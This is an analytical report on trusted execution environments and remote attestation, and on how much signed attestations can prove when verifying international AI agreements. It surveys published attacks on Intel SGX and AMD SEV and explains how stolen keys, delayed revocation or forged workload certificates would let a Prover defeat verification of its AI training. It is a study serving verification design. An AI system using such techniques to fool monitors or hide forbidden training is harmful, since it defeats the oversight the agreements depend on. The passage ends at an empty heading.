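# Documented breaks of trusted execution environments and the weight of attestation evidence

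## How a chip vouches for the software it runs

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of the software it is running. The processor, or a small security chip beside it, computes a fingerprint of the software, signs it with a secret key that should never leave the hardware, and sends out the signed result, called an attestation. Cloud customers use attestations to check that a rented machine runs what they loaded onto it, and companies use them to keep badly maintained laptops off their networks.

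More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed using the same mechanism to verify international agreements. A state that had agreed to limit its AI development would have its own chips produce attestations about the models it trained, and other states would accept these as evidence of compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the state or company under scrutiny the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. This use is harder because the Prover owns the machines, keeps them in its own buildings for years, and can hire specialists to take the chips apart. Academic researchers with far fewer resources have extracted signing secrets from commercial processors, including an AMD server chip (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). The details of how attestation works determine how much a signed statement proves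 when the party it concerns may have broken the device that signed it, and whether a stolen key also discredits records made before the theft.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore identify a file. When the file is software that a machine has loaded, engineers call its hash a measurement. A measurement does not describe what the software does, so whoever receives one must already have the hash of the version they will accept, and must have some other reason to believe that this version behaves well.

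A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature establishes that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not identify the signer, which causes most of the trouble with stolen keys.

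The person checking must also know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. They can confirm this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The manufacturer signs the certificate for the chip's key with a key of its own, then certifies that key with a higher one. The chain ends at a root certificate, which is signed with the same key it certifies. Because no higher key certifies the root, the person checking has to obtain the root certificate through a reliable channel and protect their copy. If a key leaks, its issuer can revoke it by publishing a notice that nobody should trust the key or its certificate any longer.

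A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as an isolation boundary that the hardware enforces. The chip encrypts the protected memory with keys that neither the host's operating system nor its hypervisor (the software that divides one server into many virtual machines) has. A TEE is only meant to stop the owner from reading or changing what happens inside it, so the owner can still switch the machine off.

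Five technologies supply most of the attestations at issue.

- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which dates from 2015, protects a small region inside a single program, called an enclave. A special enclave signed by Intel issues the attestation, a data structure that Intel calls a quote.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine, so that customers need not rewrite their programs. Its quotes still come from an SGX enclave, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, and TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX.
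- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) also protects whole virtual machines, encrypting their memory and tracking which machine owns each page of it. A separate small processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, produces and signs the attestation reports.
- A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a small security component that stores keys and a running record of measurements, and it offers no protected space for ordinary programs. Its quote is a signed report of that record, as the glossary by OpenSecurityTraining puts it, with a random number to show freshness.
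- GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation of AI chips, extends a protected virtual machine onto the graphics processor and encrypts the traffic between the two. It cannot work alone, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain, but needs a processor with TDX or SEV underneath it.

On a server with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the checking party receives two attestations: a TDX quote about the virtual machine and a separate report about the GPU. A false statement in either can make the combined evidence unreliable.

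### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in this exchange. The Attester is the device that produces the signed statement, called Evidence. The Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign. The Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. Software then appraises the Evidence and passes the result to the Relying Party, which decides how to act on it. *RFC 9334* calls this software the Verifier, but the literature on AI agreements reserves that word for the inspecting party. This report calls the software the checking service and uses Verifier for the inspecting party, which is the Relying Party in the RFC's scheme.

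The two can run on the same machine. The RFC also allows a passport-like arrangement, in which the device gets a signed result from another party's checking service and presents it wherever needed. A Verifier that distrusts the Prover would presumably want to run the checking service itself.

When the machine starts, code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip runs first. It measures the next piece of software before handing over control. That piece measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each layer must be unable to alter what the layer below recorded about it, since otherwise bad software could falsify its own record. A TPM keeps the record in registers that nobody can directly overwrite. As tpm2-software (2020) documents, a new measurement m changes a register's content from r to H(r ‖ m), the hash of the old content joined to the new measurement.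 One short value thus depends on every measurement and the order in which they were added.

Next the Verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The device combines its measurements with the nonce and its firmware version numbers, then signs them all with its attestation key. If the signed data contains the same nonce, the device must have signed it after the Verifier sent the nonce. The Prover therefore cannot reuse a report from before the machine was compromised.

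The checking service now tests the certificate chain, revocation status, the signature on the report, and the measurements. Gu and colleagues traced this process for the NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation AI chip. Its chain has five certificates. The chip supplies the lowest two, for its attestation key and its device identity, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, including the root. The checking service replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It verifies the signatures along the chain and checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

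Then it fetches the report and verifies its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one measured component. Finally, it downloads signed manifests of expected values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the firmware, compares them with the report record by record, and rejects the report if there is any mismatch.

NVIDIA provides the root certificate, the revocation status and the expected values for its own firmware, so it is both Endorser and Reference Value Provider. A Verifier that distrusts NVIDIA, or the government NVIDIA answers to, gets little assurance from the four tests.

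Revocation also takes effect with a delay. Intel requires its customers to keep local copies of its revocation lists and related data, and these copies currently expire 30 days after download. A checking service that refreshes them only when they expire could keep accepting a revoked key for weeks.

A pass also provides only limited evidence about timing. Most measurements date from start-up, so they may be far older than the signature, and the machine's state can change a moment after signing. The nonce proves only that the device signed after a certain moment, and nothing in the attestation sets a latest possible date for the signature. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own, so proof of existence, meaning independent evidence that a record existed by a certain date, has to come from elsewhere.

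### From the root certificate to the attestation key

Everything so far assumes that no private key has been stolen. The keys form a hierarchy, and the false statements a thief could sign depend on the level of the stolen key.

The root secret is a value fixed in a chip at manufacture. The chip's other keys are either derived from it or certified by it. On an H100, the fused secret is the device identity key. The GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the attestation key, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

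AMD's scheme is more elaborate, because AMD wanted the key itself to show which firmware version the chip was running. On the older SEV chips each processor had one unchanging key, and the firmware version was merely a field in the report. Anyone who extracted the key through old, flawed firmware could write the newest version number into that field. With SEV-SNP, the company introduced a versioned key. Shen and Qin describe the derivation. Call the root secret s₂₅₅ and apply a hash function over and over:

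s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and in general sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ).

Firmware of version v uses a key derived from sᵥ. On the Milan generation, the chip runs this procedure three times in a row, for the boot program, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an attacker who captures the value for version 10 can compute those for versions 9, 8 and so on, but not the one for version 11. Updating the firmware therefore gives the chip a key that the attacker cannot compute. But anyone who has the root secret, which starts the chain, can compute the key for every version, including future ones.

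The manufacturer's keys sit above the chip's key in the certificate chain. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) specifies one root key and one intermediate key for each product line. Siena processors share the Genoa line's keys. The certificates for both keys are valid for 25 years, and the certificate for a single chip at a single firmware version is valid for seven.

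Intel's attestation certificates all trace back to one root certificate, which expires at the end of 2049 (Intel, 2020). Under the root are two intermediate authorities, one for servers with several processor packages and one for machines with a single package. These authorities issue a certificate for each machine at each security level, and the machine's certified key then certifies that the attestation key came from genuine hardware. Intel uses another key to sign the data that a checking service uses to determine which firmware versions count as up to date.

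| Key in the wrong hands | What its holder could falsely state | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's root key | That any key at all belongs to a genuine chip, including chips nobody ever made | AMD: one product line (two for Genoa and Siena). Intel: every SGX and TDX machine |
| Intermediate key | The same, until the root authority revokes it | AMD: as for the root. Intel: all single-package or all multi-package machines |
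| Intel's key for version data | That a machine with known flaws is up to date | All Intel machines that depend on the data |
| Root secret of one chip | That the chip ran any software, under any firmware version | One chip |
| Intel's certified machine key | That an invented attestation key arose on that machine | One machine at one security level |
| Attestation key | That the chip ran any software | One chip; for AMD, at one firmware version |

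The lower rows understate one danger, which is that a stolen chip key can be used to impersonate many chips unless the checking service verifies which chip signed each report. According to an AMD slide deck, AMD's reports carry a chip identifier that links them to the right certificate. But a service that checks only that the signer is a genuine AMD product would accept reports signed with one stolen key as coming from a thousand different servers. Birkholz and colleagues warn against treating all of a manufacturer's devices alike when the purpose calls for particular ones. A Verifier in an AI agreement would need a register of the Prover's chips and would have to match every attestation to an entry in it.

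The secrets may also exist outside the chips. When the owner of an Intel server registers it directly with Intel, Intel's registration service stores the machine's shared platform keys in encrypted form, and a flag in the certificate records this. AMD issues certificates on request for any legal combination of version numbers, including versions it has not released. A Milan chip has about 537 million such combinations, so AMD must be able to compute the matching public keys without querying the chip. This suggests that AMD's key server holds the chips' secrets, or values from which it can derive them, though this is not explicit in the specification.

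Keys are also vulnerable at the factory. *RFC 9334* notes that when a manufacturer generates keys outside the device and copies them in, the keys must exist somewhere in unencrypted form, and their safety can depend on physical security such as locked doors. A manufacturer, or a government that can compel one, may therefore have an easier way to get a usable key than stealing it from the Prover's own chips.

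### Three kinds of failure

The value of an attestation as evidence depends less on how clever an attack was than on which of three things the system lost.

A TEE loses confidentiality when an outsider reads data it should have hidden, such as a hospital's records or the weights of the Prover's model. This harms the data's owner. But as long as the exposed data do not include a signing key, the machine's attestations remain true, because it ran the software it measured, and a Verifier could still rely on them.

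Loss of integrity means that a genuine chip signs a measurement that does not match the running software. Either a wrong value reached the component that signs, or someone changed the software after the chip had measured it. The signature and certificates are genuine, and all four tests pass. TPMs are exposed to this by design because a TPM does not examine software itself, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, and another component has to supply the values. The attacker still has to produce each false attestation through that particular chip, while it is running and in answer to a live nonce. Once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, later attestations from the same chip can count as evidence again.

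Anyone who obtains the attestation key, or the root secret behind it, can sign any measurement on an ordinary laptop, even after the chip has been scrapped. They can use any nonce, including one the Verifier sent two years earlier. Unlike in the other two failures, no genuine chip takes part. A software patch cannot make the key secret again, so the issuer has to revoke it or move the machine to new keys, as Intel does in TCB recovery.

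*RFC 9334* makes a similar distinction, warning that an attacker who compromises the device or the provisioning of its keys can "forge Evidence or manipulate the Attesting Environment". Either way, the forged attestation passes every check but states something false, and the Verifier cannot tell from it which of the two happened. A forger with the key only has to hide a file, while one who needs the chip has to keep a tampered machine running where an inspector may find it.

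Manufacturers did not design these products to withstand an opponent like the Prover. Shen and Qin note that the usual security model for confidential computing excludes physical attacks. Gu and colleagues' model for NVIDIA's GPUs includes an adversary with access to the host machine, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

### Workload certificates

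An ordinary attestation covers what a machine loaded. Verifying an agreement on AI would require knowing what the machine then did, and Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates for this purpose. In these certificates, the Prover's chips sign a statement about how a result came about, for example that specific code and data produced a certain trained model, or that a certain model produced certain text. The simplest certificate might contain hashes of the code, the data and the finished model under one signature. The Verifier could later ask to examine a model and check its hash against the certificate. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version already exists as open-source software.

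In outline, their fuller design works by declaration and checking. When the Prover loads a job onto a cluster, it declares whether the job is training or ordinary use of a model, and where in memory the model and the data will sit. System software on the chips checks this declaration against what the code and data actually do, so the Prover must not be able to replace that software. It cannot assume that the cluster's output is the model, because a Prover could encode forbidden model weights in something that looks harmless. The software can then run the agreed safety tests itself, or sign a log so that the Verifier can run them later under confidential computing, without seeing the Prover's secrets.

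Accurate certificates are of little use if the Prover can discard the unfavorable ones, so the design also has to show that none are missing. The chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they have issued and report it, signed and with a fresh nonce. Or each certificate could record the computing time it covers, so that a Verifier who knows how many chips the Prover has can check whether the certificates account for all the chips' time. In a stricter variant, chips would limit their own functions unless they received confirmation that their certificates had arrived.

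All of this depends on nobody being able to disable the start-up protection, and the Prover being unable to read or overwrite the private key, without leaving traces. If the Prover obtains the key, the safeguards against missing certificates fail along with the certificates themselves, because the same chip signs the count of certificates issued. The Prover could also defeat the comparison of hours by inventing an innocent training run that fills exactly the hours a forbidden run used, and signing a certificate for it.

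Baker and colleagues do not claim that present hardware meets these conditions. They call the track record of hardware security features mixed at best, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, so a remedy might mean replacing millions of expensive chips. They judge that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have unfixable flaws that let a Prover get around them, although existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. They therefore treat on-chip evidence as one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as separate monitoring devices and human sources.

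No agreement in force appears to rely on workload certificates, though the evidence is indirect and a private arrangement between companies might leave little public trace. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation among possible mechanisms and describes the existing rules in the EU, the United States and China as based on audits and self-reporting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an international agreement that would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and says the developer should not be the only one to hold them.

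The US and Chinese governments have so far only discussed holding talks. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI safety as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when the Asia Society Center for China Analysis published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, is the most recent joint treatment and was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

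## Intel SGX: stolen attestation keys and the renewal of trust

SGX's quoting enclave, the Intel program that issues quotes, holds the machine's attestation key in the same kind of protected memory that Intel offers to customers. Between uses, the key is stored on disk, encrypted under a sealing key that only Intel's own enclaves can obtain. A flaw that lets someone read enclave memory can therefore expose the attestation key along with customers' data. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since 2018, and Intel has responded by changing the processors' internal code and replacing the attestation keys.

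### Five breaks

Two teams found Foreshadow independently. According to their website, *Foreshadow*, researchers at KU Leuven reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from the Technion, the Universities of Michigan and Adelaide, and the Australian research body Data61 reported it on 23 January. The attack needed only software, and its basic form did not need administrator rights. It exposed an enclave's entire memory, however carefully the developer had written the program inside. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, extracted keys from Intel's own enclaves and used them to forge attestation quotes. These convinced a remote party that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX and under the researchers' complete control.

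Plundervolt (2019) used the processor's software-controlled voltage settings to cause errors in an enclave's calculations, which revealed encryption keys in use there. The researchers did not extract an attestation key, although attestation relies on similar cryptography and a more refined attack might have reached one. Intel responded by letting the machine lock those settings, and attestation now shows whether they are locked. Two years later, an attack called VoltPillager achieved a similar effect with hardware. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists no patch for VoltPillager, because physical tampering of this kind falls outside the threats that SGX is meant to resist.

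SGAxe, from researchers at Michigan and Adelaide, followed in June 2020 and built on their earlier attack, CacheOut. In *CacheOut* (2020), they had extracted only test keys because they could not get their machine into a state that Intel trusted. With SGAxe they took production keys from a fully updated machine that Intel did trust, and Intel's online service then accepted quotes they had written themselves. According to their website, *CacheOut*, they also set up a Twitter bot that would sign anyone's quote on request. The attack again needed only software. The Hacker News (2020) reported it together with CrossTalk, in which researchers in Amsterdam obtained enclaves' private keys from a different core of the same processor.

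In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation key from the official quoting enclave, which would again have let them sign any measurement. The attack required administrator rights on the physical machine, so a cloud customer confined to a virtual machine could not have used it. That restriction protects customers from one another but does not protect a Verifier, since the Prover administers its own machines. The team also warned that the flaw might undermine TDX, whose attestations depend on SGX.

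Daniel Moghimi of Google disclosed Downfall on 8 August 2023, after an embargo of nearly 12 months. Any program on an unpatched machine could exploit it without special privileges, and the affected processors included many in cloud data centers. Moghimi showed that Downfall could be used to steal sealing keys. Attackers in the earlier breaks had used sealing keys to decrypt the stored attestation key, so Downfall also cast doubt on every quote from an unpatched machine.

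None of these attacks was likely to leave evidence. The Foreshadow team thought detection was unlikely because the attack does not show up in ordinary log files, and an attacker with administrator rights could alter the logs anyway.

### Group signatures and per-machine certificates

In SGX's early years, someone who stole one machine's attestation key could sign quotes as an unidentified member of a large group of machines. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains that Intel first aimed SGX at personal computers and wanted their owners to stay anonymous. Intel therefore used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each machine obtained its own private key by running a protocol with Intel's servers, but all the machines in a group shared one public key. Anyone with the public key could confirm that a member of the group had signed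 a quote, but could not tell which one. The quote did carry a group number, which corresponded to a type of processor and a version of its internal code. Intel kept the public keys to itself and ran an online service that checked quotes for relying parties.

Suppose a thief extracts one EPID key and writes a program that imitates a thousand enclaves. All thousand quotes pass, and the relying party cannot tell that the same key signed them all. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, concluded that a single leaked key endangered trust in the whole system until Intel revoked it. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) also notes that the holder of such a key can impersonate any machine in the group. Intel could revoke individual keys and did revoke those taken with Foreshadow, but it first had to learn of the theft. The researchers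 had told Intel about their attacks, but a Prover who stole a key would have no reason to do so.

The register of chips that a Verifier needs would also have been useless under EPID, because nobody could have matched a quote to an entry in it.

Intel's replacement for EPID, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), uses ordinary signatures and the per-machine certificates described above. The relying party can check quotes itself, using certificates and status data from Intel, instead of sending them to Intel's service. According to *AGAPECert* (2022), Intel made the change because some users did not want to outsource trust decisions and others could not depend on a single online service. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) reports that Intel had deprecated EPID.

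With DCAP, a stolen machine key represents only one machine. A checking service can therefore detect when many supposed servers share a certificate, and Intel can revoke that certificate without affecting other machines. DCAP offers much less protection against a Prover who steals the key of a chip on the register and signs false statements with it, because the certificate matches the register entry.

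### How TCB recovery works

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for SGX to be secure. It includes the processor, its microcode (the internal code that controls how it carries out instructions) and Intel's own enclaves. When someone finds a serious flaw in one of them, Intel carries out a five-step process called TCB recovery.

1. Intel writes a fix, usually new microcode. Motherboard manufacturers have traditionally delivered it inside a BIOS update, the BIOS being the firmware that starts the computer. SGX treats the operating system as a possible enemy, so Intel could not rely on it to install the fix.
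2. The fix raises a security version number. The processor compares the number of any new microcode with the current one and refuses to go back to a lower one, as an Intel moderator, Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, explains. Attestations report these numbers for every component of the TCB.
3. The machine obtains new keys. As with AMD's versioned keys, a thief who captured a key before the update cannot calculate its successor. Intel then issues a certificate for the machine at its new level.
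4. Intel signs and publishes new status data, which list the versions it considers secure for each type of processor.
5. A checking service with the new data finds that the old version is no longer on the list of secure ones, and gives the machine the status "out of date".

The third step matters most after a theft. A thief who still has the old key can keep signing with it, but its certificate states the old level. Writing a higher version number into the quote does not help the thief, because the checking service takes the level from the certificate. EPID keys also depended on the firmware version, according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022).

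The BIOS updates came slowly. Van Schaik and colleagues collected every update they could find from six manufacturers and checked them for fixes to six SGX vulnerabilities. Half of a typical manufacturer's products had the fix 52 days after disclosure. The median was 25 days at HP and 125 at Lenovo, and these figures leave out products that never received a fix. Microsoft shipped the same microcode through Windows within a week in three of the six cases and within 83 days in the others. But microcode loaded that late in start-up could not raise the version number on EPID machines, so a computer could be protected and still fail attestation. Intel has since let server operating systems raise the number while the machine is running. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* shows which fixes can use this route on each processor and which still need a new BIOS.

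TCB recovery works for flaws that new microcode, a new enclave or a changed setting can fix. It can restore trust even after attackers have stolen attestation keys, unless they also got the secret from which the processor derives the new ones. Intel acknowledges that parts of the processor's logic are immutable, and a flaw there cannot be fixed if no microcode can work around it. New microcode also does not stop an owner who attacks the hardware through the voltage supply, as with VoltPillager, or through the memory bus, as in attacks published in 2025.

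In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an old Intel Celeron chip. Heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains that a machine certifies its attestation key with a key derived from this root key. The practical damage appears small. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, a vendor's analysis, found that the extracted values were still encrypted and that the weakness affected only end-of-life chips.

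Chips can also lose security updates as they age. Intel had already stopped supporting Skylake, the first generation with SGX, when Downfall appeared, and Skylake machines got no fix. For other ageing products, Intel may offer further updates only for a fee. An agreement that relied on SGX would therefore need to specify when the Prover must retire its chips.

### ÆPIC Leak, from report to enforcement

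A vulnerable machine keeps its trusted status until Intel enforces a recovery. Intel deliberately delays enforcement by what it calls a grace period. Intel explains that under EPID the machines were anonymous and often outside the service provider's control, so immediate enforcement might have cut off many users who had not had a chance to update. Because every quote went through Intel's service, the same delay applied to everyone, including companies that wanted no delay.

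The recovery from ÆPIC Leak shows how long this could take. Borrello and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, date their report to 8 December 2021, and the table uses that date. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website that accompanies the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, gives 5 December. The table also tracks Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' transactions private.

| Date | Event | Days from disclosure |
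|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel | −244 |
| 22 December 2021 | Intel acknowledges the findings | −230 |
| 9 August 2022 | Public disclosure | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | Van Schaik's team confirms that Secret Network is exposed | 53 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines | 56 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel enforces the fix on some processors | 112 |
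| January 2023 | Enforcement reaches popular servers and desktops | 145 to 175 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for enforcement | 210 |

A vulnerable machine could therefore pass attestation for 112 days after the flaw became public, or for at least 145 days if it was one of the popular models. Counted from the private report, those periods were 356 days and at least 389 days. Under Intel's original plan, the period after public disclosure would have been 210 days. Intel brought the date forward only after van Schaik's team had disclosed what they could do in the meantime.

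The researchers had bought a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with a vulnerable processor and joined Secret Network as an ordinary participant. Intel's service still rated the machine as trusted, so the network sent it the master secret that all participating enclaves shared. The researchers extracted this secret, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. They also extracted the server's EPID key. Secret Network later moved to a new master secret, but neither this nor Intel's recovery could restore the privacy of the old transactions. The developers estimated that 4 percent of the machines admitted before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, and nobody can establish whether any of their owners had already extracted the secret.

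Even an enforced "out of date" status has no effect if the relying party ignores it. PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, accepted out-of-date machines because few of its users would install a BIOS update. Van Schaik's team took the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack for which patches had long been available. They used the key to forge a quote, and with it obtained the disc decryption keys from the manufacturer's server.

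As with ÆPIC Leak, Intel delayed enforcing an earlier set of fixes, which it had planned to enforce in its production service from 19 July 2022. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, Sahira_Intel announced that Intel had postponed this, hoping to start no later than 18 April 2023, because of feedback from partners and functional problems on some products.

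### Status data up to a year old

By the time of Downfall, Intel had changed the procedure. On the day of disclosure, it published new status data for anyone who requested the "early" version, while its own online service would enforce the fix later in the year. Companies and projects that relied on SGX could protect themselves at once, but they had to change their checking services to request and apply the early data.

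Developers of SGX-based blockchains who tried this found that Intel's server briefly returned either the new data or the old, insecure data for the same processor, depending on whether the request used capital or small letters in the processor's code. Since Intel signs every status record, the developers proposed a public archive where anyone could later check what Intel had declared secure and when, and whether it had signed contradictory versions. Such an archive would be useful to a Verifier that distrusts Intel.

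The gap between the early and the ordinary data then grew. In *Act now*, written for the confidential-computing vendor Fortanix, Beekman (2025) reported that the valid versions had once been at most six weeks apart. He wrote that outdated data stayed valid after disclosure for up to six months in the March 2024 recovery and for 12 months in the November 2024 recovery. A cloud provider could delay a security update for a year without its customers being able to tell.

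Intel's own pages confirm the 12 months. Its older guidance on grace periods gave a delay of about six to eight weeks, which fits Beekman's account of the earlier practice. Its current schedule shows the longer one:

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| No. 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| No. 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| No. 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

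The schedule does not go back to 2024, so it is no check on Beekman's figures for that year's two recoveries, but it does show that the one-year delay has become regular policy. Scott_R_Intel also states that a request without a special parameter gets the standard data, so an operator who never looks into the matter gets the longest delay. A checking service with the default setting will not receive data on the February 2026 TDX fixes until February 2027. Intel listed five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, so such a service can easily be several behind, and in April 2026 it would have lacked all three in the table.

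Before 2025, even a careful relying party could be misled by outdated status data. Under DCAP, the checking service often gets these data from the machine's owner, who keeps a local copy. The old and new versions both carried valid signatures from Intel, and according to Beekman, a service that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not distinguish them. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of the numbers of its recent recoveries, so a checking service can now compare the number in the data it received with the newest on the list.

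A strict Verifier would fetch the early data itself, check the number, and reject every machine that is out of date. It would also have to refresh its data on the day of each disclosure instead of waiting for the 30-day expiry. But if motherboard manufacturers need 52 days to release a fix, an honest Prover's machines will fail verification for those 52 days, and a dishonest Prover can blame its own failures on the same delay. Intel's newer method of updating a running machine should shorten the delay where it applies.

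The status data can also wrongly give a machine a bad status. Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that in May 2025 Intel's service required a BIOS update on some machines for which an update through the operating system should have been enough. An inspector who took the resulting bad status as a sign of cheating would have blamed the machine's operator for Intel's mistake.

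### The case for the defence

Intel's record is better than a list of breaks suggests. Researchers reported Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak to Intel, and Intel's own employees found some of the flaws it disclosed in June 2022. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists a microcode fix on every affected generation for every attack that reads enclave data directly, except Downfall on Skylake. In a passage quoted by the software vendor Anjuna, the Foreshadow team wrote that they had exploited an implementation bug and had not undermined the design of SGX. The SGAxe team knew of no malicious use of its attack. Most importantly, the version numbers give a relying party signed evidence of whether a remote machine has received its fixes, which few security products offer.

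These are good arguments for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. They are weaker between a Verifier and a Prover, because status data covers only flaws that somebody has reported. For 244 days before ÆPIC Leak was disclosed, and for almost a year before Downfall was, even the strictest checking service would have accepted a vulnerable machine as fully up to date. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because the attacks leave so few traces. More than one group can also find the same flaw. Two teams reported Foreshadow within three weeks of each other, and at least three other groups had told Intel of the leak behind CacheOut or published signs of it. A state with its own laboratory could find the next flaw too and, unlike the academics, keep it secret.

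## AMD SEV: keys exposed in the security processor and false measurements

Intel's attestation key sits in the same kind of protected memory as customers' data, so one flaw can expose both. AMD keeps the key that signs SEV-SNP reports inside the AMD Secure Processor, which has its own memory and runs its own AMD firmware. Someone who reads a customer's memory on an AMD server therefore gets the customer's data but not the signing key. However, every attestation depends on this one small component, and researchers have taken control of it several times.

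### Attesting a whole virtual machine

AMD introduced SEV in 2016 to encrypt each virtual machine's memory under a separate key. In 2017 it added SEV-ES, which also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, according to an AMD white paper. SEV-SNP came with the third generation of EPYC server processors. The EPYC generations are code-named Naples (built on the Zen 1 design), Rome (Zen 2), Milan (Zen 3), Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5).

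When a server starts a protected virtual machine, the Secure Processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory. The virtual machine can then request a signed report at any time, over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The report contains this initial measurement, the firmware version numbers, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. If those bytes contain the hash of a public key that the virtual machine has just created, the recipient knows that the matching private key is inside that virtual machine and can safely send it a secret such as a disk password.

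The measurement is taken at launch, so later changes to the virtual machine's memory would not show in subsequent reports. SEV-SNP protects against such changes by recording who owns each page of memory. An attacker who defeats this protection can alter the software without changing the measurement.

### One key for the life of the chip

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) reported extracting the signing keys of three Naples processors. An attacker had to install modified firmware on the server, either with physical access to a memory chip on the motherboard or, on some manufacturers' boards, remotely through the ordinary update mechanism. As proof, they signed the paper's title with an extracted key and published the signature, which anyone can check against AMD's certificates.

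AMD confirmed the flaws and published corrected firmware, but this did not restore trust in the affected chips. Naples processors accepted any older firmware that AMD had signed, so an owner could reinstall the vulnerable version, extract the key, and then update again. AMD told the researchers that it could block the old versions by changing the key the chips use to check firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard manufacturers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

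Blocking the old firmware would not have helped once someone had taken a Naples chip's key, because that key never changes and stays valid for as long as the chip exists. A customer could require a minimum version of SEV's interface, but only the firmware enforced that requirement. Modified firmware could report any version, so the customer could not tell whether a machine had really been updated.

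The key could come from any SEV chip, including one in a different machine. With it, a cloud provider could present an ordinary server as a protected one. Buhren and colleagues point out that a provider might do this to save money, because virtual machines can share identical pages of memory only if those pages are unencrypted. An administrator with such a key could also pose as the destination server during a virtual machine's migration and receive the keys to its memory.

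The team proposed that each chip derive its signing key from both its secret and its firmware version, and AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP's versioned key.

### The secret beneath the versioned key

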